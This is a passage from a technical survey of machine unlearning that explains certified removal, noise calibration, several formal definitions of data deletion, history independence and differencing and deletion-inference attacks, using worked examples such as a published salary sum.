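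Even retraining has a limited capacity if an adversary picks the deletions. Suppose a model estimates the mean of fair coin flips recorded as 0 or 1. If the adversary picks every 1 for deletion, exact unlearning gives 0, which is the correct mean of the remaining data but a bad estimate of the coin's true mean, 1/2.

### What ε allows an attacker to do

Suppose a challenger flips a fair coin and hands over either an unlearned or a retrained model. Let p be the probability that the attacker correctly identifies an unlearned model, and q the probability that it correctly identifies a retrained one. If T is the set of models that the attacker would call "unlearned", the definition gives p ≤ e^ε(1 − q) + δ. Taking all the other models as T gives q ≤ e^ε(1 − p) + δ. Adding the two and solving for the average of p and q gives

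accuracy ≤ (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1).

When δ is tiny, the upper limit on an attacker's accuracy is about 52% at ε = 0.1, 62% at ε = 0.5, 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8. A certificate with ε = 8 therefore allows an attacker who is almost always right. Real attackers may do much worse, and measuring their accuracy requires running actual attacks.

If δ = 0, seeing the model multiplies an attacker's odds that it went through unlearning by at most e^ε, whatever the starting odds. An attacker who thought this 1% likely could become at most 2.7% confident at ε = 1 and at most 97% confident at ε = 8.

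### A Newton step and noise

Most certified methods move the model towards the retrained one, prove a limit on the distance that remains, and add enough noise to hide that distance. For a model with a single best setting of its parameters, such as logistic regression with regularisation (a penalty on large parameters), the procedure is:

1. Train on D until the parameters w* minimise the loss. At that point the gradient of the loss is zero.
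2. When F leaves, compute the gradient g of the loss on R at w*. It is generally no longer zero, because the examples in F no longer contribute to it.
3. Compute the matrix H of second derivatives of the loss on R, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move.
4. Take a Newton step to w* − H⁻¹g. This would be the exact minimum on R if the loss were a quadratic function.
5. Prove that the new parameters are at most a distance Δ from the true minimum on R.
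6. Add independent Gaussian noise to every parameter, with standard deviation σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε.

The loss in least-squares regression is quadratic, so step 4 gives the retrained model exactly and no noise is needed. For logistic regression, a small error remains.

The last step can require noise much larger than the difference it hides. Suppose a service stores the mean of 1,000 people's numbers, each between 0 and 1, and doesn't correct it when one person leaves. The mean of the other 999 numbers differs from the old one by at most 1/1,000, so Δ = 0.001. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10^−5, the square root is about 4.84 and σ is about 0.0097, almost ten times Δ. The service could instead get the retrained mean exactly, without noise, by multiplying the old mean by 1,000, subtracting the person's number and dividing by 999.

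*A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (Guo and Cao, 2026) states the noise formula as a theorem about indistinguishability from A(R). As written, the theorem cannot hold when A returns the exact minimum, because the retrained model has no noise but the unlearned model does. The formula is valid if the retrained model gets the same noise, which is how Sekhari and colleagues define the reference.

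Brimhall and colleagues attacked certified deep unlearning, a version of the Newton method for neural networks. Their adversary had the original model, and their retrained models apparently had no noise added. Neither condition matches a certificate of this kind, so the attack doesn't refute one. Brimhall and colleagues suggest that certified removal with a tight enough bound may be adequate against attackers who lack the original model. According to Guo and Cao, certified deep unlearning adds fresh noise after the Newton step, so it is not deterministic.

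Guo and colleagues instead add the noise during training, as a random linear term in the loss, so A itself is random and A(R) can serve as the reference. Their Newton step is then deterministic, so the method cannot pass the computational unlearning game even though it is certified.

The training noise also limits how many removals the service can make before retraining. Each removal leaves some error, so U adds up the error bounds, and the service retrains once the total exceeds what the noise can hide. For one million photographs of scenes, a setting that allowed more than 10,000 removals at ε = 1 and δ = 10^−4 lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. Removing unusual examples brings the service to the limit sooner. When the model had to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, oddly shaped digits required the largest corrections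 and typical ones the smallest.

### Trade-off curves

In the example of the mean, ε = 0.5 allows an attacker to be right 62% of the time. In fact, the attacker must distinguish two bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.0097 and centres 0.001 apart, and the best possible guess is right 52% of the time. The certificate is correct but loose, because a single pair (ε, δ) describes Gaussian noise poorly.

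*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition in which an attacker runs a statistical test to decide whether a model was retrained or unlearned. Let α be the probability of calling a retrained model unlearned (a false alarm), and β the probability of calling an unlearned model retrained (a miss). The attacker can lower α by accepting a higher β. The trade-off curve gives the lowest possible β for each α, and certification requires this curve to stay above some limit.

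For Gaussian certifiability, the limit is the curve for telling a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean μ, when both have standard deviation 1:

β ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. Pandey and colleagues call this parameter ε, but it is on a different scale from the ε above, and the differential privacy literature usually calls it μ. At even odds the attacker's best accuracy is Φ(μ/2), or 69% at μ = 1. In the example of the mean, μ is 0.001/0.0097, or about 0.10. An attacker who accepts false alarms half the time can then detect at most 54% of unlearned models, whereas the limit from ε = 0.5 would allow 70%.

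The definition is particularly useful for models with many parameters. If the unlearned and retrained parameters are a distance Δ apart before noise is added, then μ = Δ/σ regardless of the number of parameters. Only the noise along the line between the two points makes them harder to tell apart, because the two distributions are identical in every other direction.

Gaussian noise can never satisfy the version with δ = 0, because the ratio of the two probabilities grows without bound in the tails. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a form of Laplace noise, whose average length is dΔ/ε for a model with d parameters. The typical length of Gaussian noise is √d·Δ/μ. With 10,000 parameters and ε = μ = 1, the Laplace noise has length 10,000Δ and the Gaussian noise 100Δ. Zou and colleagues found that when the numbers of parameters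 and examples grow together, one Newton step is not accurate enough even for deleting a single example, but two steps are. The second step reduces Δ, so the longer noise does less damage. Pandey and colleagues prove that one step is enough with Gaussian noise.

Their simulations of logistic regression, with equal numbers of parameters and examples from 500 to 5,000, agree with the proof. With one step, the gap in test loss between the unlearned and retrained models shrank roughly as 1/√d under Gaussian noise but didn't shrink under Laplace noise. Both methods used a privacy parameter of 0.75, which limits an attacker's accuracy at even odds to similar levels, 65% for Gaussian and 68% for Laplace. But part of the Gaussian method's advantage comes from a weaker requirement on rare events. At a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the attacker's detection rate can be at most about twice that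 rate under the Laplace guarantee and about 31 times that rate under the Gaussian one.

Both papers also guarantee indistinguishability only with high probability over the choice of dataset, whereas Guo and colleagues require it for every dataset. This weaker guarantee lets Pandey and colleagues drop two common assumptions about the loss on each example, namely that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction and that its curvature is never too large. Sekhari and colleagues and the 2024 paper with the dimension-free capacity rely on assumptions of this kind. The two assumptions do not hold together when there are about as many parameters as examples, even in ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large parameters. The penalty provides the curvature, but it is divided among n examples, so each example's loss gets only 1/n of it, which vanishes as n grows.

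### Neural networks

All of these proofs require a loss with a single minimum, which neural networks generally don't have. Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by certifying only a network's last layer, which is a linear model. The earlier layers must be trained either on public data that nobody will ask to delete or with differential privacy. In the second case, the ε of the earlier layers adds to the ε of the last one. With privately trained earlier layers and a total ε of about 0.1, this method reached 71.2% accuracy on a set of house-number photographs, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

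Certified deep unlearning, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, applies the Newton step to the whole network. Because H may have directions in which the loss curves downwards, the method adds a damping term λI (a multiple λ of the identity matrix) and moves to

w* − (H + λI)⁻¹g.

A large λ makes the step well behaved but also short, which keeps the unlearned model near the original. This may partly explain Brimhall and colleagues' finding that unlearned models stayed closer to the original than retrained models did.

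The noise has to be very small for a network to keep working. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters. At ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5, σ is 4.84Δ for each parameter, so the noise vector is about 16,000 times as long as Δ, the distance it hides. The method is therefore useful only if Δ is tiny, and proving that it is requires strong assumptions about how smoothly the loss changes.

Guo and Cao found that the usual bounds on Δ get worse when deletions are not a random sample of the data, as may happen in practice if most requests come from one country or concern one topic. In their experiment with a small network on CIFAR-10, the more the deletions skewed the remaining data, the further the unlearned model's performance fell below that of a retrained one. Their method replaces the single Newton step with a series of shorter ones. After each step, it compares the actual drop in the loss with the predicted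 drop and takes shorter steps if the prediction was poor. The loss then only has to be smooth near the path the parameters take.

Their proof requires a limit on how fast the gradient can change anywhere in each region, but in practice they suggest estimating this limit with a few iterations of a numerical method. If the estimate is too low, the noise may be too small for the claimed ε. The theorem also uses the distance to a single minimum on R, whereas a network trained from fresh random parameters could end up near any of many minima. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *The Unseen Threat* that certification methods assume a unique minimum or a unique long-run distribution of models, which may limit their use for complex models.

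Hsu and colleagues also compared the accuracy of several methods with formal guarantees. When they removed half of one class from CIFAR-10, noisy gradient descent, which fine-tunes on R and adds noise to each step, reached 90.7% test accuracy, compared with 93.3% for retraining. On a much smaller dataset with five classes, the Newton method of Guo and colleagues reached 91.8%, compared with 94.8% for retraining. The comparison lists no ε beside these figures, so readers can't tell how strong a guarantee came with each drop in accuracy. Hsu and colleagues ran the Newton method on ResNet-18, and Guo and colleagues state that their proof doesn't cover the losses of such networks.

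*A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) addresses the case where a provider no longer has the original training data.

### Does a small enough ε make the model useless?

Cryptographers would want ε and δ to be negligible, not 0.1 or 1, but Brimhall and colleagues argue that this would make the model useless. They consider a service that adds differentially private noise to a model's answers and responds to a deletion request only by drawing fresh noise. To pass the computational unlearning game, the service needs a negligible δ and an ε of at most ln(1 + μ(λ)) for some negligible function μ. But the adversary could ask it to forget the entire dataset. The unchanged model would then have to be indistinguishable from one trained on nothing, so it would be no more useful than an untrained model.

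The guarantee weakens as more records are deleted. If removing one record changes any probability by a factor of at most e^ε, removing n records one after another changes it by a factor of at most e^(nε), a property known as group privacy. For 50,000 images and ε = 10^−9, nε is 0.00005, so the training data has almost no effect on the answers. With ε = 0.1, nε is 5,000, and the bound on the combined effect of all the data is too loose to prevent the model from learning.

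The argument applies to services that do nothing when they receive a request. It doesn't show that a tiny ε is impossible for certified removal in general, because a U that changes the model can make it useless after everyone has left even if it was useful before. Least-squares regression, nearest neighbours and SISA all achieve ε = 0 and still learn from their data. Brimhall and colleagues say that their claim concerns noise added to a model's answers and doesn't necessarily extend to differentially private training.

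### Slightly altered photos

Hsu and colleagues raise a different objection, that a model can pass for retrained on the forgotten photos themselves and still recognise slightly altered copies of them. They call this residual knowledge. For a forgotten photo x with label y, they measure it by the ratio

r = Pr[the unlearned model answers y on x′] / Pr[the retrained model answers y on x′],

where x′ is a randomly altered copy of x within a small distance τ. If r is above 1, the unlearned model recognises altered copies more often than the retrained one does. With τ of about 0.03, more than 7% of the forgotten images in CIFAR-10 showed residual knowledge.

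They also prove that some disagreement between the two models is "inevitable" under (ε, δ)-unlearning. The theorem gives a minimum probability that the models disagree on x or on some altered copy of it, and this minimum is never more than

2δ/(1 − e^−ε).

At ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5, that is about 0.00003. The theorem also assumes that the models disagree on at least half of all possible inputs, most of which would look like random noise to a person. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a practical problem than the theorem is.

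A valid certificate of (ε, δ)-indistinguishability already covers altered photos because, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge, the guarantee survives any further computation on the model, including a search for revealing photos. At ε = 0.1, an attacker who tries every possible alteration can correctly guess whether the model was unlearned or retrained at most about 52% of the time. Of the eight existing methods they tested on CIFAR-10, only noisy gradient descent has a formal guarantee, so the results mostly concern methods without one. Two separately retrained models would also disagree on some altered photos, so residual knowledge indicates failed unlearning only to the extent that it exceeds this normal variation.

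To fix this, Hsu and colleagues fine-tune the model so that it stops recognising altered copies of the forgotten photos. They regard r below 1 as more tolerable than r above 1, which makes sense if the aim is to keep the model from recognising the photos, but both are failures of indistinguishability. On CIFAR-10 the fine-tuned model misclassified 14.6% of the forgotten images, while the retrained model misclassified 9.5%, and an attacker could use that difference as a clue. They also note that guarding against larger alterations makes the loss less smooth, which increases the ε that a proof can certify.

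## Comparing the real world with one where the data was never given

Exact unlearning and certified removal compare one model with another. But a service also has databases, logs, published statistics and exchanges with its users, and any of these can preserve information about a person who has left. Garg and colleagues therefore define deletion for the service as a whole, by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the person had never sent the service anything.

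### Deletion-compliance

The definition involves three parties:

- the collector, meaning the service that holds the data;
- the requester, a user who sends the collector some data and later deletes all of it;
- the environment, which stands for everyone else, including an attacker who may tell the requester what to send and when.

In the real world, all three interact until the collector has processed the requester's deletions. In the ideal world, the collector and the environment run the same programs, but the requester stays silent throughout. The comparison covers the collector's state (the contents of its memory at the end) and the environment's view (everything it has sent and received). The collector is deletion-compliant if, for every efficient requester and environment,

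(state, view) in the real world ≈ (state, view) in the ideal world,

where ≈ means that the statistical distance is negligible in the security parameter λ. There is also a computational version, in which only polynomial-time tests count, and a perfect version, in which the distance is zero. None of these versions needs a simulator, because the ideal world is a second run of the same collector without the requester.

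The collector's state and the environment's view have to match across the two worlds as a pair. Suppose the collector always keeps one random-looking string and sends another to the environment. If Alice has contributed data, the collector encrypts it with the string it keeps and sends the result. Each string looks random on its own in both worlds, but anyone who holds both strings from the real world can read Alice's data.

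Garg and colleagues prove that a data collector running a simple storage service can be deletion-compliant. Whenever a user stores an entry, the collector issues a random λ-bit password that the user needs to look up or delete it. Without passwords, an attacker could look up Alice's entry before she deleted it. Even if the service had no lookup function, an attacker could store an entry under Alice's name and later learn that she had requested a deletion by checking whether that entry had disappeared from the collector's memory. The collector also needs a storage format in which deleted entries leave no gaps or markers.

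The definition assumes an honest collector because the comparison covers only the memory that the collector discloses. Garg and colleagues mention special cases in which a collector could prove deletion, for example if its storage is limited or the data is in quantum form.

In *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, Cohen and colleagues point out a loophole in this model. The collector can reread its random bits at any time, but those bits don't count as part of its state, so it could encrypt its memory with them and avoid deleting anything. Cohen and colleagues let the collector read each random bit only once, so it has to store any bit it needs again.

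### Why the requester may not talk to anyone else

The environment may send messages to the requester, but the requester may not reply. If replies were allowed, the environment would detect the requester's silence in the ideal world, and no collector could satisfy the definition.

Garg and colleagues give a subtler reason. Suppose a collector gives each user a pseudonym by scrambling their name with a secret key that can also unscramble it. Alice registers and becomes "x7f3". She then opens a second account under the name "x7f3" and deletes the first. The collector erases the first account, but it can still recover "Alice" by using the key to unscramble the name on the second. Nobody told the collector that the two accounts were connected, so it would be unreasonable to expect it to erase both.

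The rules exclude this case because the requester has to delete everything it sent. If Alice opened both accounts, she must ask the collector to delete both. If the "x7f3" account stayed, it would have to belong to the environment, which had no way to learn the pseudonym from Alice.

But the rule of silence can also hide real faults. Cohen and colleagues describe a collector that ignores Alice's deletion request if any other user has sent it her secret account identifier. This collector is deletion-compliant because under the rules Alice can never reveal the identifier. Real users do share such identifiers, so Alice's data could stay in the collector's memory after she asks for its deletion.

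### From one deletion to many

Garg and colleagues define the deletion-compliance error as the largest statistical distance that any requester and environment can produce between the two worlds. They prove that the error for k deletions is at most k times the error for one, if the users who delete act independently. If one deletion has an error of 0.001, 100 deletions have an error of at most 0.1.

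The proof silences the users one at a time. It starts with the real world and treats all the users except the last as part of the environment. Only the last user is now a requester, so silencing that user changes the outcome by at most the error for one deletion. Repeating this k times silences everyone, which gives the ideal world. The argument fails if users react to what the collector tells other users, because the last user would then have to pass information to people who are now part of the environment. The argument covers people who fill in a survey separately, but it may not cover friends who compare the replies they get.

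One application is a research organisation that publishes nothing but keeps a differentially private summary of its volunteers' data, and never updates the summary when someone leaves. The organisation has to be careful about when it computes the summary. If it always did so at the 1,000th response, an attacker could submit 999 responses, and a summary would exist only if Alice had also responded. Garg and colleagues therefore have the collector wait for a random number of responses between λ + 1 and 2λ, and then summarise a random selection of λ of them. The error for one deletion is at most

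ε + 1/λ + a negligible term.

With λ = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.011 for one deletion and 0.22 for 20 independent ones. Since neither ε nor 1/λ is negligible, the proof establishes only approximate deletion-compliance. A second collector, which trains a model and handles deletions by exact unlearning, has an error of at most 1/λ plus a negligible term.

### The published sum and a bulletin board

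In the salary example, the collector publishes 227, Alice asks for deletion, and the collector publishes 175. If it then keeps only the other four salaries and their total, its state is the same as if Alice had never joined. But the environment has seen 227, which never appears in the ideal world. An attacker can tell the two worlds apart every time, so the published sum is not deletion-compliant.

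The collector can't change this after the request, because the failure occurred when it published 227. Since it doesn't know who will leave, it would have to hide each user's data from all the others from the beginning. A public bulletin board can't do that, because if Bob reads Alice's post before she deletes it, his view contains a post that would not exist in the ideal world.

Even a much smaller leak can make a collector fail the definition. Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, describe a collector that gives each new user a random identifier and reveals whether the current number of users is odd or even. If Alice joined before Bob, he is the second user and learns "even", whereas he would have learned "odd" if she had stayed silent. They also note that the exact-unlearning collector of Garg and colleagues offers no public way to query its model,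 because the answers could reveal a requester's data.

Garg and colleagues chose this strictness deliberately, because a collector that has passed data on can no longer make sure that every copy disappears. They also offer a conditional version for a collector that stores its users' files with a larger company, which requires the collector to delete properly only when the larger company does too. Godin and Lamontagne object that this requires an assumption about the environment, which is supposed to represent an attacker. The conditional version also doesn't help the bulletin board, since the board's readers have not promised to forget anything. Gao and colleagues (2022) proposed a weaker notion that lets others learn that a deletion happened but not which record it removed, though Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out that exact sums and bulletin boards fail this too.

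### Simulating the collector's memory

Godin and Lamontagne separate deletion from privacy. Their definition places no limit on what others learn about the requester. It requires only that the collector's memory, after the deletion, contains nothing that the simulator can't reconstruct from what others have seen. There is no ideal world with a silent user. Instead, a simulator receives the environment's view of its exchanges with the collector and produces an imitation of the collector's state, such that

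(simulator's output, view) ≈ (collector's state, view).

The same simulator must work for every requester and every environment, and the requester may talk to anyone. Godin and Lamontagne call this weak deletion-compliance, while Cohen and colleagues call it simulatable deletion.

The published sum can now pass. The environment's view includes the messages in which Bob, Carol, Dan and Erin sent their salaries, so the simulator can store those four numbers and add them to get 175. For the bulletin board, the simulator starts with an empty board and replays everyone else's posts and deletions. This gives the board without Alice's posts, which is what an honest collector should have. If the collector had kept a post of Alice's that nobody had read, the simulator couldn't reproduce it and the collector would fail.

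Cohen and colleagues point out that a board with read receipts could keep every post that another user has seen and still satisfy the definition, because the simulator can copy those posts from the environment's view. The salary collector could likewise keep the old total of 227 once other users had received it. It could then subtract the other four salaries, which it still has, to get Alice's salary of 52.

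In the extreme case, a collector can satisfy the definition without deleting anything by sending its entire memory to everyone it deals with. Godin and Lamontagne acknowledge this and reply that their definition is for honest collectors, which would not behave this way. That reply is a fair answer to deliberate evasion, but it is less convincing for the board with read receipts, an ordinary product whose operator could keep deleted posts without trying to evade anything.

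Simulatable deletion and privacy together imply the original definition, deletion-compliance. If the error of simulatable deletion is ε₁, and silencing the requester changes the environment's view by a statistical distance of at most ε₂, the collector is deletion-compliant with an error of at most 2(ε₁ + ε₂). In the other direction, deletion-compliance implies simulatable deletion only under an assumption about how the collector uses randomness. Suppose the collector stores a random number x and gives the user f(x), where f is easy to compute but hard to reverse. It properly deletes x on request. The simulator has only the remaining users' f(x) values and can't find their x values, so this reasonable collector doesn't satisfy simulatable deletion. Godin and Lamontagne suggest letting users choose x themselves.

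Their definition handles multiple deletions more easily than deletion-compliance does. The error for k deletions is at most 2k times the error for one, and the users don't have to act independently.

A common way to delete files from a disk satisfies neither definition. A provider encrypts each file with a separate key and deletes the file by overwriting the key. Nobody can read the file any more, but its encrypted contents still take up space, which reveals how much data people have stored and deleted. Giving the simulator the lengths of the requester's messages could fix this, but Godin and Lamontagne decided against it because their definition could then no longer be compared with deletion-compliance.

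They also suggest that a collector could publish its code together with the simulator's, so that an auditor could run both and check whether their outputs look alike.

### Explaining the collector's state without Alice

Cohen and colleagues propose a definition called deletion-as-control. The collector may use Alice's data freely until she asks for deletion. Afterwards, its state may depend on her data only through the effect she has already had on other people. They test this with the following experiment:

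1. The collector draws random bits R and interacts with Alice and the environment, who may also talk to each other. The run ends once the collector has processed Alice's deletion.
2. A simulator receives R, the collector's final state and all the messages that the environment sent to the collector. It outputs new random bits R′.
3. A fresh copy of the collector runs with R′ in place of R. Alice is absent. A dummy program sends the environment's messages again in the same order, whatever the collector replies.

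The collector satisfies (ε, δ)-deletion-as-control if there is a single simulator such that, for every Alice and every environment, R′ is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from R and the fresh copy ends in exactly the same state as the original with probability at least 1 − δ.

Here the simulator produces only the random bits. It already has the collector's real state, so the test would be trivial if it could output a state directly. It has to find ordinary-looking random bits that would have led the collector to the same state without Alice. If such bits exist, the collector could plausibly have reached that state even if Alice had taken no part.

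Suppose a collector's entire memory is one string of bits, which starts out random. The collector combines each incoming message with the string by XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they are the same, and it ignores deletion requests. If the memory starts as 1010, Alice sends 0110 and Bob sends 0011, the memory becomes 1100 and then 1111. The simulator undoes Bob's message by combining 1111 with 0011, which gives 1100. A collector that started with 1100 and received only Bob's message would also have ended with 1111, and 1100 was just as likely a starting string as 1010. The collector therefore passes with ε = δ = 0, even though it ignored Alice's deletion request. If it had also kept a copy of the starting string, 1010, it would fail, because starting from 1010 with only Bob's message gives 1001, not 1111.

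Computing the published sum needs no random bits. Replaying the other four users' messages gives their four salaries and the total of 175, which matches the real state. A collector that keeps the old total of 227 fails, because the other users' messages can never produce that number. The definition is therefore stricter than simulatable deletion about what the collector may keep. It still allows the collector to have published 227, so it does not protect Alice's salary from anyone who wrote that total down.

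Suppose Bob copies Alice's post on the bulletin board and publishes it as his own before she deletes hers. The dummy still sends Bob's copy in the replay, even though Alice's post is no longer there to copy. The board may therefore keep Bob's copy but must delete Alice's post.

Cohen and colleagues decided to restrict the collector's state. They had considered restricting only what it does after the deletion, but a collector that behaved correctly while keeping old data could publish that data later.

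"Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten" acknowledges that failing its deletion-as-control test does not correspond to any particular attack. When a collector fails deletion-compliance, someone can tell from its state and the environment's view whether the requester took part. When it fails deletion-as-control, its state can't be plausibly explained by a run without the requester, and it is less clear who could exploit that. Deletion-as-control also can't express partial deletion. When someone asks Google to remove a link under the European right to be forgotten, Google removes it from results for searches related to that person's name but not from other results. A definition for this would have to protect against casual searchers but not determined ones, and neither deletion-as-control nor the earlier definitions can do that.

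### History independence

To pass any of these tests, a collector must store data in a format that does not reveal earlier operations. Cryptographers call this property history independence, an idea Daniele Micciancio introduced in 1997. A data structure has this property if the probability distribution of its memory states depends only on what it currently contains, and not on how those contents came about. For example, adding Alice's record and then deleting it must produce the same distribution as never adding it.

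A sorted list is history-independent because its layout depends only on its current entries. Hash tables, which calculate a storage position from each entry, usually are not. Many mark a deleted entry's position with a "tombstone" so that later searches still work. The tombstone shows that an entry was deleted, and its position gives a clue to what the entry was. Updating a sorted list gets slower as the list grows, but Cohen and colleagues point to a history-independent hash table from 2007 whose operations take constant time on average.

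Retraining fits this framework if the training data counts as the contents and the model as the layout in memory. Training on D and then unlearning F leaves R as the contents, and so does training on R from the start. History independence therefore requires both procedures to give the same distribution of models, which is the definition of exact unlearning. If the distributions only have to be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable, the requirement corresponds to certified removal.

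Cohen and colleagues prove that any collector with (ε, δ)-history independence satisfies deletion-as-control with the same ε and δ, as long as deleting a user cancels everything that user did. Perfect retraining therefore satisfies deletion-as-control, and Cohen and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that it also satisfies simulatable deletion. In both cases, the collector must keep only the remaining data. Perfect retraining does not in general satisfy deletion-compliance if the collector publishes its models, as the published sum shows.

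Most published definitions of unlearning are weaker than history independence in at least one respect. Some cover only deletions from an initial batch of data. Others constrain the published model but not what else the collector keeps, so the collector's later behaviour may still depend on deleted data. Nearly all assume that users choose their requests without looking at earlier outputs.

Assuming that requests are fixed in advance can make a guarantee worthless. Suppose a storage program publishes a random 128-bit string when it starts. If the first entry anyone adds is that string, the program logs every later operation. Otherwise, it ignores everything. For requests fixed in advance, the chance of matching the string is 2^−128, so the program is history independent except with negligible probability. But a user who reads the string can trigger the logging every time. Cohen and colleagues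 therefore define an adaptive version of history independence, in which an adversary chooses each operation after seeing the previous outputs, and use it in their proof.

### Four test systems

Cohen and colleagues compare the definitions on four services:

- private cloud storage, where only the owner of a file can retrieve it;
- a public bulletin board;
- batch learning, where the collector gathers data for a while, trains one model and publishes it;
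- a public directory of phone numbers, which also reports each week how many different people have looked up a number so far.

| Service | Deletion-compliance | Retraining-based unlearning | Simulatable deletion | Deletion-as-control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage | Suitable | Does not apply | Suitable | Suitable |
| Bulletin board | Too strict | Does not apply | Satisfied without any real deletion | Suitable |
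| Batch learning | Suitable | Suitable | Satisfied without any real deletion | Suitable |
| Directory with statistics | Too strict | Does not apply | Satisfied without any real deletion | Suitable |

"Too strict" means that no version of the service can satisfy the definition. "Satisfied without any real deletion" means that some version can satisfy it while deleting nothing, although better versions may too. For example, Godin and Lamontagne's bulletin board does not record who has read which post, so it has to delete Alice's posts to satisfy the definition.

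Cohen and colleagues chose these four services to show where the earlier definitions fall short, so their own definition predictably does well on all of them. Their result for deletion-compliance in batch learning also depends on their having loosened that definition to allow an (ε, δ) difference, which a differentially private model can meet. The original definition allows only a negligible difference, and meeting it would make the published model useless, much as in Brimhall and colleagues' argument about noisy answers.

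The directory is the hardest of the four because its two parts need different treatment. When Alice leaves, the collector removes her number from a history-independent list but doesn't correct the weekly count. The count comes from a pan-private algorithm, which stays differentially private even if an attacker sees its memory once. History independence would require the collector to correct the count, while deletion-compliance and differential privacy would forbid it from publishing Alice's number at all.

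To count each person only once, the collector also keeps a list of people it has already counted. It has to remove Alice from that list too, so it counts her a second time if she comes back and looks up a number. The guarantee does not cover people who return.

The proof for the directory treats it as two collectors running side by side. So far, Cohen and colleagues have proved safety only for combinations in which all parts except one satisfy deletion-as-control perfectly and give replies that do not depend on random bits. It is not yet known which other combinations are safe.

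### Private models that ignore deletion requests

For batch learning, a collector can satisfy deletion-as-control by training the model with differential privacy, erasing the training data and then ignoring every deletion request. A differentially private model likewise satisfies certified removal without being changed.

The experiment with simulated randomness shows why this works. Suppose a collector with five users publishes the number of users plus random noise from a Laplace distribution, with ε = 0.1. The noise is 0.8, so it publishes 5.8. Alice then leaves, and the published number stays the same. The simulator finds that the other four users and noise of 1.8 would also give 5.8. This explanation is plausible because noise close to 1.8 is about 90% as likely as noise close to 0.8. For a differentially private model, the simulator similarly looks for random bits with which training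 on everyone except Alice would have produced the same model, and differential privacy ensures that it nearly always finds some.

This collector is not history independent. Suppose it has 1,000 users and publishes a noisy count of about 1,000, and then all of them ask for deletion. The count can be plausibly explained without any given user, but not without all of them, because with no users it would exceed 500 with probability only about 10^−22. Retraining would require the collector to replace the count with one close to zero.

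Cohen and colleagues report that Thudi and colleagues reject definitions under which a provider can do nothing and still claim to have unlearned. Cohen and colleagues disagree, because if one person has almost no influence on a model, there is almost nothing to remove. Exact unlearning also sometimes requires no change to the model, as in the k-means method of Ginart and colleagues. But their argument depends on ε being small. At ε = 8, which allows an attacker to be right almost every time, it would be hard to maintain that the person had almost no influence.

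Ignoring requests also has a practical advantage. The model stays as accurate as it was, however many people leave. A collector can even keep improving the model as new users arrive. For convex losses, which have no separate valleys in which training could get stuck, Cohen and colleagues give a bound on the gap between the collector's model and the best model for everyone who has ever contributed. For fixed privacy parameters, it shrinks roughly like

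d^(1/4)/√n,

where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of contributors, including those who have since left.

This guarantee is much weaker for people who withdraw their data as a group. By group privacy, an ε of 0.1 for each person gives a group of 50 a combined ε of 5. If all of one clinic's patients withdrew, the model could keep much of what it had learned from them as a group. Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation and point out that the GDPR gives the right to erasure to individuals. The GDPR also does not apply to anonymous information, but it is unsettled whether a differentially private model counts as anonymous.

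Cohen and colleagues make an exception for data that a company should never have had. In a 2021 settlement with the photo-sharing app Everalbum, the US Federal Trade Commission first adopted "algorithmic disgorgement", which takes away models a company built from improperly obtained data. A differentially private model would still benefit from all that data taken together, so they argue that differential privacy should not protect a company from this remedy. They note that Achille and colleagues (2023) seem to disagree, since that group wrote that differential privacy can in many ways be considered the "gold standard" of model disgorgement.

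## Attackers who see the model before and after deletions

In the salary example, the service publishes 227, Alice leaves, and the service publishes 175. Anyone who saw both totals can subtract them to get her exact salary, 52. Neither total is enough alone, since 227 includes four other salaries and 175 leaves hers out. The service has still unlearned perfectly, since retraining without her data would also give 175.

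Retraining from scratch can't prevent this differencing attack. The computational unlearning game doesn't rule it out either, although its adversary has the original model. That adversary only has to distinguish the unlearned model from the retrained one, and the two are identical when unlearning is done by retraining.

### Guessing which record left

Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, turn the attack into security games. Unlearning in these games means full retraining, so an adversary who wins has not exploited a sloppy shortcut. The game for deletion inference goes as follows:

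1. The challenger draws a dataset, picks two of its records at random and shows them to the adversary.
2. The challenger trains a model on the whole dataset and lets the adversary query it.
3. The challenger flips a coin, deletes one of the two records accordingly, and retrains.
4. The adversary queries the new model, but no longer the old one.
5. The adversary guesses which record is gone.

Gao and colleagues propose an attack that needs only four queries. It computes the model's loss on each record before and after the deletion and picks the record whose loss rose more.

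This works because training aims to minimise the total loss. If it succeeds, retraining without a record can't raise the average loss on the remaining records or lower the loss on the deleted one. When the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected rise in the deleted record's loss equals Feldman's memorisation score. The cat photo labelled "chair", with its score of 0.89, would therefore be easy to spot, unlike an ordinary cat photo with a score of zero.

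On small datasets of house prices and diabetes patients, the attack found the deleted record 99.8% of the time for linear regression and 72% to 80% of the time for a neural network. Results for classifiers varied more. Against neural networks, the attack was right 93% of the time on a dataset of irises but only 54% on a dataset of wines. An attacker who doesn't know the records' labels can pick the record whose prediction changed more. This method was almost as accurate for regression and usually less accurate for classification. Gao and colleagues also deleted 100 images at a time from networks trained on 15,000 or more, and the attack picked the deleted image from most pairs.

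### Rebuilding the deleted record

In the deletion reconstruction game, the adversary queries the model before and after the deletion of a random record and must produce something close to that record without seeing any candidates.

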